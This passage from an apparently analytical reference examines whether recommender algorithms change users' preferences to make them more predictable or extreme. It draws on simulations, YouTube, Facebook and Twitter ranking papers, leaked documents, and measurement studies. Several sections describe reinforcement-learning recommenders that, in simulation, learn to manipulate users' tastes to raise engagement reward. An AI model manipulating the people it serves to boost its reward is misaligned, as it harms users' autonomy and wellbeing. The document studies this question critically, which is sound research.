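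In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, predictable users are more valuable by design, and the recommender can make users more predictable. A planning recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences to a single region far from where they began. A myopic recommender had a weaker effect in the same direction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate users would lead to manipulation. Because the simulation assumes that predictable users are worth more and that feeds can create them, it can't support Russell's premise on either point.

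The study does test its detection method, which uses only data that a platform would have. The researchers took 7,500 records from earlier recommenders, each covering ten rounds of items shown and choices made. They trained a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from the user's history. They used an assumed rule of choice to predict clicks from those preferences, and adjusted the network until the predictions matched users' actual choices. To evaluate a new recommender, they let it interact with the network instead of with people. In each round, the recommender shows items, the network simulates a choice, and that choice is added to the history for the next round.

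The estimates were nearly as good as those calculated with the true rules of preference change, and assuming a moderately wrong rule for how users choose made them only slightly worse. But the researchers have to supply such a rule, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

To judge which shifts are acceptable, Carroll and colleagues use two "safe" reference points instead of defining a good shift. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the "natural" preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. For each set of preferences, they score how much the items she chose would have appealed to her. The penalized recommenders maximize the sum of these two scores and ordinary engagement. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated users.

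| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized planning recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but from items that would have been worth nothing, on average, to users with their initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement by 30 percent, which is a large loss for a company, although the paper calls it slight. The penalized planner has the highest sum because it was trained to maximize that sum. More usefully, a recommender trained entirely on choices simulated by the neural network did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. A company could in principle train a safer recommender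 this way without first trying unsafe ones on its users.

### Drift without planning

In several models, users develop extreme tastes even though the recommender does no planning, and in some it does no learning either. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied users whose interest in an item can reinforce itself, typically rising when they click on the item and falling when they pass it over. They proved that if strong interest tends to keep growing and strong dislike tends to keep deepening, repeatedly showing a user the item will push them toward one extreme or the other. The theorem doesn't cover users who get bored, such as someone who tires of cricket after the fortieth video.

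Jiang and colleagues then compared five recommenders, each showing 5 of 100 items per round for 5,000 rounds. Drift was fastest with the one that picks the items whose appeal will grow most, which maximizes long-run clicks. It was slower with one that knows exactly what the user likes now, and slower still with two that learn her tastes by trial and error. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift. In this model, optimizing for long-run clicks therefore speeds up a drift that the users, as assumed, would undergo even with random recommendations.

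A steady supply of new items can stop the drift under some recommenders, because no item has to appear very often. New items help less if an "item" stands for a whole category, as the model allows, because a feed can show new cricket videos every day and still repeat the same category.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a more realistic system, which gives users and items numerical features and predicts a "like" from a score of how well they match. They proved that the user's feature vector keeps growing and never settles. In their simulations, the probability that the user would like an item moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the rest. The simulated users became easier to predict, even though the system neither planned ahead nor was rewarded for changing them.

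But this result depends on a strong assumption. The model sets the user's true chance of liking an item equal to the system's estimate plus a push in the same direction. If the system wrongly predicts that she will like something, she will like it even more than predicted. She has no independent taste to correct the error, so nothing stops the feedback loop. Facebook (2021), where three of the researchers worked, summarized the finding more cautiously, as holding "for certain user behaviors".

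Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown over a week had contained borderline nudity. For 37,000 of them, they cut the recommender's scores for such videos to a tenth, and they left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw less of this content, and its members' likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. The recommender had evidently been showing these people more borderline videos than was good for engagement. The experiment did not measure whether their tastes had changed.

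The outcome can reverse if simulated users choose among recommendations by how much they value each one, as in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West. Blindly following the recommendations would lead to extreme content, but most of these users don't want it and pick something else. The recommender can then learn to show it less.

### Language models as users

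Recent simulations replace the hand-written rule with a language model that plays the user. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a level of stubbornness and an opinion on an 11-point scale from −1 to 1. One user at a time writes a post, and the language model determines how each reader's opinion changes. The direction of the change isn't specified, so a backlash is possible but not built in. The model can also respond to tone, which a purely numerical rule doesn't take into account.

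Recommendations either added connections between users or showed individual posts to people outside the author's network. In both cases, opinions generally ended up more spread out and further from neutral than without recommendations, by up to 0.12 on the study's measures. The recommender followed fixed rules based on shared contacts and, in some runs, similar opinions. It did not learn or maximize engagement, so the study cannot show whether an algorithm would learn to polarize users. Recommendations also gave each post more readers, so part of the difference may come from people reading more posts rather than from which posts the recommender chose.

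*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its language-model users memory and a persona and lets recommenders respond to them over repeated rounds. It measures the variety of content shown and how concentrated the recommender's internal codes become, neither of which directly shows whether anyone's preferences changed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) warns that simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them. These assumptions are harder to inspect when language models simulate the users, because they lie in how the model has learned to imitate people rather than in a line of code.

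Recommenders are also starting to be trained on simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a learned model of users to supply the training rewards, and tests it in place of a user over ten rounds of recommendations. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the simulated engagement changed accordingly. They call the model a useful proxy for human behavior but "not an oracle". If such a model simulates lasting effects of content on taste, a recommender trained on it could learn to exploit them, including effects that real people don't show.

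## Company papers, leaked documents and code: what feeds were built to maximize

When Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, neither YouTube nor Facebook ranked its main feed mainly by clicks. Both companies already used some software that planned ahead for a user's future behavior. YouTube used it to select candidate videos for the ranker, and Facebook used it to decide whether to send notifications. As far as public documents show, the main rankers of the time did not plan ahead, but YouTube has since added reinforcement learning to its final ranking.

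### YouTube's objectives

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, a March 2012 announcement to video makers, said that recommendations had depended on how many clicks a video received. Time watched would now count for more, though clicks would still matter. Later that year YouTube told video makers that the old system had rewarded sexualized thumbnails. The new system favored videos that led to longer viewing sessions, counting both the next view and "successive views thereafter."

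Crediting a video for what people watch afterward is a step toward planning, but it is unclear how far YouTube took this. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes YouTube's objective as the time a viewer will probably spend on the recommended video itself. YouTube's researchers still called the home-page ranker myopic in 2019.

YouTube now says its goals are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their "long-term" satisfaction. It measures satisfaction partly by asking viewers to rate videos in surveys. But most recommendation systems still rely on behavior to estimate satisfaction, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). Surveys also don't remove the incentive to change people. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob, the reluctant conspiracy theorist, would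 give later conspiracy videos five stars.

### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a planning recommender that YouTube was already using. Its learning method, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The recommender was one of many programs that picked candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked. Its reward added up several user activities over 4 to 10 hours, in a mix that the paper doesn't give.

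That is long enough for the program to be rewarded for some changes in taste. In the earlier worked example, the shift produced a net gain after more than six recommendations, which a keen viewer could get through in an evening. But a political conversion that took months would not increase the program's reward unless the steps along the way also increased activity within hours.

The training method made it harder for the program to find elaborate strategies. The program learned from logs of videos that earlier recommenders had chosen. Chen and colleagues corrected for differences in how the old and new systems chose the current video, but to keep the estimates stable they ignored differences in what the two systems would recommend afterwards. A video therefore got credit for the activity that followed it under the old system's recommendations. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, provoking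 a left-wing user helped the recommender only because it later switched to left-wing articles. A program trained on logs without that switch would get little credit for provoking her. YouTube continuously retrained its program on new data, which reduces this problem, but some of the data came from other recommenders.

The paper's best-known result, a 0.85 percent increase in the time people spent watching, came from a correction for showing several videos at once. Both groups in the test had recommenders with the same reward and horizon, so the figure doesn't measure the value of planning. We also can't add it to the paper's other gains, because each improvement became the control for the next, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

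*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a fairer test of planning. For three weeks, a small fraction of YouTube's users got a home page whose ranker estimated cumulative engagement over a number of days that the paper doesn't specify. The control group had the regular ranker, whose model had the same structure and inputs but estimated immediate engagement. The planning version consistently produced sessions with more engagement time.

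This is good evidence that planning can help on a real platform, but the gain could have several causes. In a simulation in the same paper, the best planning recommender scored 9.7 percent higher than random recommendations, while one that didn't plan ahead scored 4.5 percent higher. The planning recommender did better by recommending higher-quality items, which kept the simulated users around for longer. The live test may have worked the same way, or the planner may have changed people's tastes, which Ie and colleagues did not measure.

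*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reported that YouTube now used reinforcement learning to combine its separate predictions about each video into a final ranking score. YouTube launched the system first on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The system's main reward is users' satisfaction with the videos they watch, and it trains on records of user behavior from the past few days.

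The system scores a video by multiplying the chance of a click by how much the click would add to future reward, compared with the user leaving the page without clicking. Leaving has some value because people who leave one page often come back through another. When the researchers set that value to zero, the watch page's own contribution rose by 0.2 percent, but the total across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent. The finished system therefore produces less reward on one page but more elsewhere on the platform.

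The first version beat the previous ranking formula by 0.21 percent on YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.38. A better model of how people scan a page then added 0.66 percent. Engineers had already tuned the old formula by automated search, so the 0.21 percent gain isn't a clean comparison of planning with no planning. Its small size still fits Freitas-Groff's doubts about how much more such systems could gain.

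Some Google researchers have looked for recommendations that change users. An abstract on *Minmin Chen*, Google Research's profile of the REINFORCE paper's lead author, describes serendipity as a quality that "changes user states" and improves long-term experience. The study used "user conversion" as its indicator, so the change may be little more than a casual visitor becoming a regular one.

### Facebook's feed

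In 2018 Facebook began ranking its feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It scored posts with a weighted sum of predicted responses, adjusted for how close the reader was to the poster. Facebook said it aimed to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from media and brands. Much of what outsiders know about the formula comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021.

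Narayanan reads those documents as showing that Facebook initially counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, and put comments in the same category. With these weights, and ignoring closeness, the three invented posts from the start of this reference would score 72 for the holiday photo, 34 for the budget report and 125 for the angry post. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. If comments stayed at 30, the scores become 72, 5.5 and 96.5, so the angry post still leads and the budget report loses most of its points. Narayanan thinks the cut may have backfired in roughly this way, since divisive posts reliably get comments.

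Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in October 2021 that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were no less active.

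The last finding casts some doubt on the idea that the system promoted anger because anger maximized engagement. People had chosen the weight of five, and the company measured no loss when it removed that weight.

Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described a leaked internal report from 2019 in which European political parties complained that the 2018 change had pushed them toward negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the algorithm. These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have reasons to blame a platform for their tone. But if they are right, the feed became more hostile because the people posting to it changed what they wrote, which could happen without any program learning to change its readers.

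### Facebook's notifications

The clearest case of planning at Facebook is outside the feed. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's reinforcement-learning software and its use for push notifications. An earlier system had added up weighted predictions, much as the feed did, and missed effects that appeared long after a notification.

The replacement used a neural-network form of Q-learning. For each possible notification, it estimated the long-term rewards of sending and dropping it, and sent the notification if the reward for sending was sufficiently higher. The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Engineers retrained the model every day on data from people who were receiving its notifications. In the live test, it initially performed as well as the old system, then outperformed it as it learned from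 its own results. Facebook adopted it for certain types of notification. A second model, for people who manage Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of data.

Before any training, the software checked whether the problem suited reinforcement learning. One check looked for a feature of the user's state that both depended on the system's actions and predicted reward. Without one, there was nothing to plan for, and engineers could use a simpler method. Facebook's engineers were therefore looking for something close to the path in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, which runs from a decision through the user to a reward.

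The program's inputs, however, were measurements such as past activity, and its only choice was whether to send an alert. A program like this could learn to get users into the habit of opening the app, but it had little ability to change their politics.

### Twitter and X

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. Documentation for the main ranking model, dated April 5, listed ten predicted responses and their weights. The table shows eight of them.

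| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Open the conversation, then like or reply | 11 |
| Open the author's profile, then like or reply | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Ask to see less, or mute or block the author | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

Twitter's scoring counted a reply as much as 27 likes, whether the reply was friendly or angry. The larger weight partly offset the fact that replies are much rarer than likes. Twitter had originally set the weights so that each type of response contributed about the same amount to the average score. What the feed amplified also depended on what people posted and how readers responded.

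Every response in the list concerns the post being ranked, so the model is myopic. But the documentation said that staff had since adjusted the weights periodically to improve unspecified "platform metrics".

In January 2026 X released code for a newer system, in which a transformer based on xAI's Grok model predicts more than a dozen kinds of response from a user's engagement history. The score is again a weighted sum, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. X left out the values of the weights, so we can't calculate from the code how much a reply counts compared with a like.

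### A/B tests as a selection process

In an A/B test, engineers give a changed algorithm to a random subset of users and compare them with a control group. Narayanan explains that engineers often track how many people open the app on a given day. Choosing algorithms this way can act as the outer loop of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. It can therefore favor algorithms that change users in lasting ways, even if every ranker is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for immediate results.

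Suppose the current feed, version A, gets 100 units of engagement per user each week. Version B gives comments more weight and gets 98 in its first week, then 100, 102 and 104. Engineers would reject B after a one-week test, but over four weeks it averages 101, so they would adopt it. Engagement may have risen because B's users grew fonder of arguing, or because the system gathered better data about what they already liked. Engineers would adopt B in either case, without needing to know which had happened.

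Much of this tuning is automatic. Wu and colleagues report that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou use search methods to adjust the weights in their ranking formulas. Large tests can detect very small effects, such as the statistically significant 0.07 percent change in viewing time that Chen and colleagues found.

The Facebook documents show this kind of selection. In early 2021 the company trained a model to recognize posts that users considered "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. Hagey and Horwitz reported a similar decision from 2020. Staff had proposed removing a part of the ranking formula that favored posts likely to be reshared in long chains. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change widely if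 it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

Longer tests can also work in users' favor. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. After a short test, it would have chosen the version that annoyed users more. Narayanan says platforms reserve such long tests for a few important decisions because six months is usually too long to wait, so they choose most changes based on effects that appear within weeks.

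A small test of a new feed detects almost none of the changes that posters would make in response to it. If only 1 percent of readers have the new feed, a political party has no reason to rewrite its posts for them. The Polish party's change of tone, if the algorithm caused it, would have shown up only after the full launch. So A/B tests could not have favored the MSI formula for making parties more negative.

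### What the documents leave out

Some deployed systems optimized a reward over a long enough horizon that changing users could increase it. But Ie et al., Chen et al., Wu et al. and Gauci et al. all measured engagement or satisfaction, and none tested whether users' underlying preferences had changed.

Outsiders can't run that test from the published material either, because the companies have not released the user histories that trained these models, and the YouTube papers omit the discount factors and the exact rewards. Live settings also change. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes a YouTube director named Beaupré as saying that the importance of each signal varies between people, between devices and even for the same person over time. Outsiders also can't tell from published code which settings a company is running today. Much less is public about TikTok, whose ranking appears to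 combine likes, comments and playing time.

The table lists the main systems in the order discussed. "Single post" means the system scores each post by the response to that post.

| System | Date | Objective | Planning horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | Until March 2012 | Mainly clicks | None described | YouTube |
| YouTube recommendations | From 2012 | Watch time | Viewing session, method unpublished | YouTube |
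| YouTube nominating program | 2018 | Unpublished mix of user activities | 4–10 hours | Chen and colleagues |
| YouTube home page, live test | 2019 | Cumulative engagement | *N* days, number unpublished | Ie and colleagues |
| YouTube final ranking | 2024 | Mainly satisfaction with videos watched | Future rewards, discount unpublished | Wu and colleagues |
| Facebook feed (MSI) | 2018–2020 | Weighted likes, reactions, comments and reshares | Mainly single post | Knight First Amendment Institute |
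| Facebook notifications | 2018 | Activity minus a penalty for sending | Long-term, exact length unpublished | Gauci and colleagues |
| Twitter main ranking | April 2023 | Ten weighted responses | Single post | Twitter's documentation |
| X main ranking | January 2026 | More than a dozen responses, weights unpublished | Single post | X's published code |

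## Measuring whether users became more predictable or more extreme

Engagement figures can't show whether a feed changed anyone's tastes, so the company papers leave Russell's claim open. Testing the claim requires measuring separately how predictable and how extreme people are, and both measurements are easy to get wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a model that forecasts clicks is log loss. For each post, the loss equals −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to what the user then did. If the model put the chance of a click at 80 percent, the loss is 0.32 bits when the user clicks and 2.32 bits when the user doesn't. Researchers average the loss over held-out data, or posts left out of training, because a large model can memorize the posts it was trained on.

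Log loss depends heavily on how often people click. A model that uses only a user's overall click rate has an average loss equal to the entropy of that rate. Suppose a user opens 20 of the 100 posts she sees each day, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per post. The platform then makes the feed faster to scroll, so she sees 200 posts and still opens 20. Her click rate has fallen from 20 to 10 percent and the entropy to 0.47 bits. By this measure she has become about a third more predictable, though her tastes may not have changed. The total uncertainty about her clicks over the day has risen from 72 bits to 94. A fairer score is the fraction of the click-rate model's loss that another model removes.

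Ranking accuracy avoids the problem of changing click rates. Its most common measure, AUC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked post above a randomly chosen ignored one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC depends on the mix of posts. Suppose a user clicks on 30 percent of cricket posts and 2 percent of opera posts, and a model predicts her clicks from those two rates alone. If the feed shows equal numbers of each, the model's AUC is 0.76. If the feed improves and shows her only cricket, the model gives every post the same score and its AUC drops to 0.5, so she looks unpredictable even though only the feed has changed.

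Researchers can also calculate the entropy of people's choices instead of forecasting them. Someone who divides her clicks evenly among four topics has an entropy of 2 bits, compared with 1.36 for someone who gives one topic 70 percent and the others 10 percent each. This measure doesn't depend on the order of the clicks. A reader who strictly alternates between cricket and politics has the highest possible entropy for two topics, even though her next click is easy to predict from her last one.

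Small samples can also make readers' interests look narrower than they are. A reader who has clicked on a single article has an entropy of zero, however broad her interests. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app and found that the categories people clicked on had much lower entropy than the categories the app recommended. The gap averaged 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the logs held more than 95,000 recommended items and only about 17,500 clicks. When Park compared equal numbers of each, the gap shrank to 0.032 among readers with at least five clicks and about 0.010 among those with at least ten. Clicks remained somewhat more concentrated than recommendations on a different measure, so the narrowing was not entirely an artifact of sample size.

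### Better forecasts of the same people

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, trained a model on donated TikTok histories to predict whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video, which happened about half the time. The model was right 66.5 percent of the time when it used the person's identity, the time, and how much they had watched so far, and 69.6 percent when it also used information about the content of each video. The people and their viewing records were the same, so the extra three points came from the change to the model. A company that made this improvement between one year and the next could easily conclude that its users had become more predictable.

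Longer histories can have the same effect. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) found that repeated clicks rose and the entropy of categories fell over successive rounds of news recommendations. It attributes this to the system identifying people's preferences early on and then concentrating on those categories, which can happen without anyone's preferences changing.

### An experiment that would settle it

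A platform could settle the question with a longer version of the experiment that Freitas-Groff proposed. It would randomly assign new users to an engagement-ranked feed or an unranked one for a year. Every month it would show everyone the same test posts, drawn at random from the whole pool. A model trained before the experiment, and never updated, would predict each person's clicks on those posts from a fixed number of their earlier test responses. People click on few random posts, so the experiment would need a great many users.

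Suppose the model removes 20 percent of the base-rate loss in both groups at the start, and a year later removes 26 percent in the ranked group and 23 percent in the unranked one. Both groups have become easier to predict, perhaps because habits settle with age, and ranking accounts for three of the ranked group's six-point gain. The frozen model will become less accurate as new topics appear, but this should affect both groups, so subtracting one group's change from the other's largely corrects for it. The platform would also have to test people who quit. If the hardest users to predict leave one feed sooner than the other, the remaining users in the two groups will differ even though no individual has changed. Putting both groups on the same feed for a few months would show whether any difference lasts.

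None of the studies described here ran this experiment, but two large ones included parts of it. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform in India to study hateful content. The platform showed randomly chosen posts to 2 million randomly selected users, while another 6 million kept the ranked feed. The study therefore included the unranked group this experiment needs, but Kalra did not test how easily a fixed model could predict either group's behavior.

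*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. Some kept a recommender frozen as it was at the start, while the rest got every improvement Netflix released. The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title was 0.5 percent higher in the group with the updated system. The simpler explanation is that the software got better at finding what subscribers liked, but without the comparison group, the increase might have looked like subscribers becoming more predictable. Both groups had personalized recommendations, so the experiment can't show what personalization itself does to people.

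### Did choices become narrower?

Most research in this area measures the diversity of what people consume. Diversity is related to predictability, since someone who watches only horror films is easier to predict than someone who watches everything, but varied habits can also be easy to predict.

The best-known long-term study, *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), used MovieLens, a noncommercial film-rating site run by the University of Minnesota. According to a summary by lead author Tien Nguyen (2014), the researchers excluded each person's first 15 ratings and any from the next three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten. They compared people who had followed recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had never followed any, using descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. Both groups rated a narrower range of films over time,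 but the range narrowed less for those who followed recommendations.

Comparing people who followed recommendations with those who didn't makes it doubtful that the recommender narrowed its users' tastes. If the researchers had looked only at the followers, they would have seen tastes narrow and might have blamed the recommender. The comparison doesn't show that recommendations broaden taste, however, because people chose whether to follow them, and those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with. Rystrøm, in *Empirical Insights into Preference Manipulation*, adds that the narrowing was small and that the study left out everyone between the two groups. MovieLens also had less commercial reason than a company like Amazon to influence its users.

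The results from Spotify are less favorable to recommenders. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 100 million subscribers. It represented each song as a point in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear on the same playlists lie close together. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs she plays and the center of those songs, so a high score means narrow listening. Unlike entropy, this score distinguishes someone who splits her plays equally between two Beatles songs from someone who splits them equally between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

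Almost everyone listened more narrowly when songs came from algorithmic playlists or radio than when they chose the music themselves. People whose listening broadened over a year tended to move away from algorithmic sources. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, neither finding shows that the algorithms narrowed anyone's taste. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, and search for music themselves when they want something new. Taste was fairly stable. Scores from July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with those from the following month and at 0.56 with those from a year later.

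A separate randomized experiment with podcasts on Spotify gives better evidence of cause and effect. One group got recommendations based on the music they played, and the other got podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. The personalized group streamed more podcasts. Each person's choices were less varied, but the choices of the group as a whole were more varied. On Netflix, people with the improved recommender played 1.2 percent more distinct titles per person. The two results are compatible because the podcast experiment introduced personalization, while the Netflix experiment only refined it.

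Masood and colleagues found no narrowing over time in what TikTok users watched. On an average day, people spent about half their viewing time on that day's five main topics, and that proportion stayed flat. About four of the top five topics changed from one day to the next. Over six months, a typical user's five main topics accounted for 21 percent of viewing time. The study had no comparison group with an unranked feed, and most participants in its related browsing sessions were under 35, but steady convergence on a few interests would have been visible in these data.

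Anderson and colleagues also tested whether listeners with narrow tastes are easier to serve, which is close to Russell's reason for thinking predictable people are worth more. For a week, they varied how Spotify ordered songs for 540,000 users of its free service. Ordering songs by similarity to a person's taste, instead of by popularity, increased streams by 25.7 percent among narrow listeners and 10.0 percent among broad ones.

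But among people who played similar amounts of music, those with broad tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Free users with broad tastes were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. This may be only because people who love music tend to have broad tastes. If broad taste does cause people to stay, optimizing a recommender to keep users for a year could make them *less* predictable.

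### Are people with extreme views easier to predict?

Russell's argument holds only if political extremity, and not just narrow taste, makes people predictable. The same person must also become easier to predict as her views harden. Showing that people who already hold extreme views have regular habits would not be enough.

Political identity helps predict political choices. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), people chose between policy proposals from the programs of Lula and Bolsonaro, rivals for the Brazilian presidency. A rule based only on political orientation correctly predicted 71 percent of the cases in which left-wing participants chose Lula's proposals. Language models trained on more information correctly predicted at least 80 percent. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models could predict more than 60 percent of survey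 answers on matters closely tied to party, such as which party is competent. The figure was 40 to 60 percent for political participation and the economic outlook, so knowing someone's party seems to help mainly with questions about parties.

Neither study compares people at the extremes with moderates. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes a little closer, using a 2022 survey of American voters, and its results give some reason to doubt that people at the extremes are more predictable. Even strong Democrats and strong Republicans held a mixture of positions. The variance of their views across issues averaged 0.61, and only a small minority of respondents scored below 0.3. The survey also measured the positions of strong partisans less precisely than that of the median voter (a standard error of about 0.22, compared with 0.18), because its questions distinguished best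 between people near the middle.

People's clicks may not match their survey answers. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) estimated how well any model could predict a person's next choice, and found that people who often chose rare items tended to be less predictable. Extreme channels are often niche, so someone who moves toward them could become harder to predict, unless she mostly watches a few favorites.

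Political posts are only part of what people see. In Kalra's experiment, the average user with a ranked feed saw 247 posts a month, of which 19 were toxic, meaning abusive political posts that mostly targeted India's Muslim minority. If a user's responses to all posts were equally hard to predict, making the responses to those 19 completely predictable would make the user only 8 percent more predictable overall. The effect could be much larger for someone who sees mostly political posts.

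A direct test would compare extreme and moderate users who have equal click rates and equally long histories, then follow people whose views change. These studies don't do that, so the premise is still a conjecture. It is plausible for political posts, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for the rest of a feed.

### Measuring extremity

Researchers who ask whether feeds made people more extreme have used at least five different measures, each with a characteristic error.

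| Measure | What it records | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extreme items shown | Exposure | Blaming the ranking for a change in what people post |
| Movement between channel categories | Consumption | Counting mislabeled viewers as converts |
| Ideology of followed accounts | Choice of sources | Treating curiosity or old habits as agreement |
| Issue extremity | Policy views | Missing people whose extreme views point in different directions |
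| Affective polarization | Feelings about parties | Treating dislike of opponents as a change in policy views |

The share of extreme items in a feed can rise after an election because people are posting more of them. It would rise in a chronological feed too, so measuring only the ranked feed provides little evidence about the algorithm's effect.

Labeling errors are a bigger problem for studies that follow viewers from moderate channels to extreme ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 viewers really prefer extreme channels, nobody's habits change, and each year researchers mislabel a random 2 percent of the other 990 as extreme. From one year to the next, about 19 people will appear to move from moderate to extreme viewing, nearly twice the number of real extreme viewers, and about 19 will appear to move the other way. A study that counts only the movement toward extreme channels will report radicalization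 that did not happen.

The accounts people follow are a weak guide to their opinions. A journalist may follow politicians she dislikes, and many people never unfollow anyone. A platform that suggests accounts can also change whom users follow before it has any effect on what they believe.

Measuring issue extremity requires deciding how to combine a person's answers. Suppose a survey scores five positions from −2 on the left to +2 on the right. One person answers +2, +2, −2, −2 and 0, and another answers +1 every time. If we average their answers, the first person scores 0 and looks like a perfect centrist, while the second scores 1. If we average each answer's distance from the middle, the first person scores 1.6 and the second still scores 1, so the first is more extreme. Strong partisans hold mixed views, which suggests that this choice matters for real voters.

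Affective polarization can rise while policy views stay the same. It can even rise when people like their own party less. Someone who rates her own party at 80 degrees and the other at 40 has a gap of 40. If both ratings fall, to 70 and 20, the gap grows to 50.

### Exposure, consumption and belief

These measures aren't interchangeable, because what a feed shows, what people do with it and what they believe can change by different amounts. In Park's news app, only 11.3 percent of the clicks that could be compared with that day's logged recommendation list went to articles on it, while 9.1 percent would have done so by chance. Most people reached articles through headlines and other parts of the app, so an audit of the recommendations alone would have missed most of what they read.

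Kalra's experiment shows how far exposure, sharing and attitudes can diverge when the feed changes. Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts than people with ranked feeds, which an audit of exposure would have recorded as a large improvement. They shared only 20 percent fewer, because they became 18 percent more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. Political attitudes did not differ detectably, so a survey of attitudes alone would have missed the changes in exposure and sharing.

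The averages also combine opposite changes in exposure. People who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49 percent less of it and shared 34 percent less. People who had seen the least were shown about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, but didn't share more. Kalra concludes that fixed tastes explain most of what people share, and estimates that a 1 percent cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16 percent. Those with the strongest taste for such posts also used the platform less and reported spending more time on other platforms, where the experiment couldn't track what they saw.

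Kalra surveyed just over 8,000 people, enough to rule out an average change in attitudes as small as 5 percentage points but far too few to detect rare cases of radicalization. If a ranked feed drove one user in 10,000 to violent extremism, a sample of that size would include fewer than one such user on average. The same rate would amount to 20,000 people on a platform with 200 million users, roughly the size of the one Kalra studied.

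## YouTube audits: do recommendations lead to extreme videos?

In 2018 and 2019, YouTube's recommendation algorithm was the standard example of one that makes people extreme. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times in March 2018 that it led from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants, from Hillary Clinton videos to left-wing conspiracy theories, and even from jogging to ultramarathons. She thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". In *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, Lewis (2020) summarizes the theory that YouTube nudges people toward more and more extreme content to keep them watching. She adds that Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google employee, later supported this theory.

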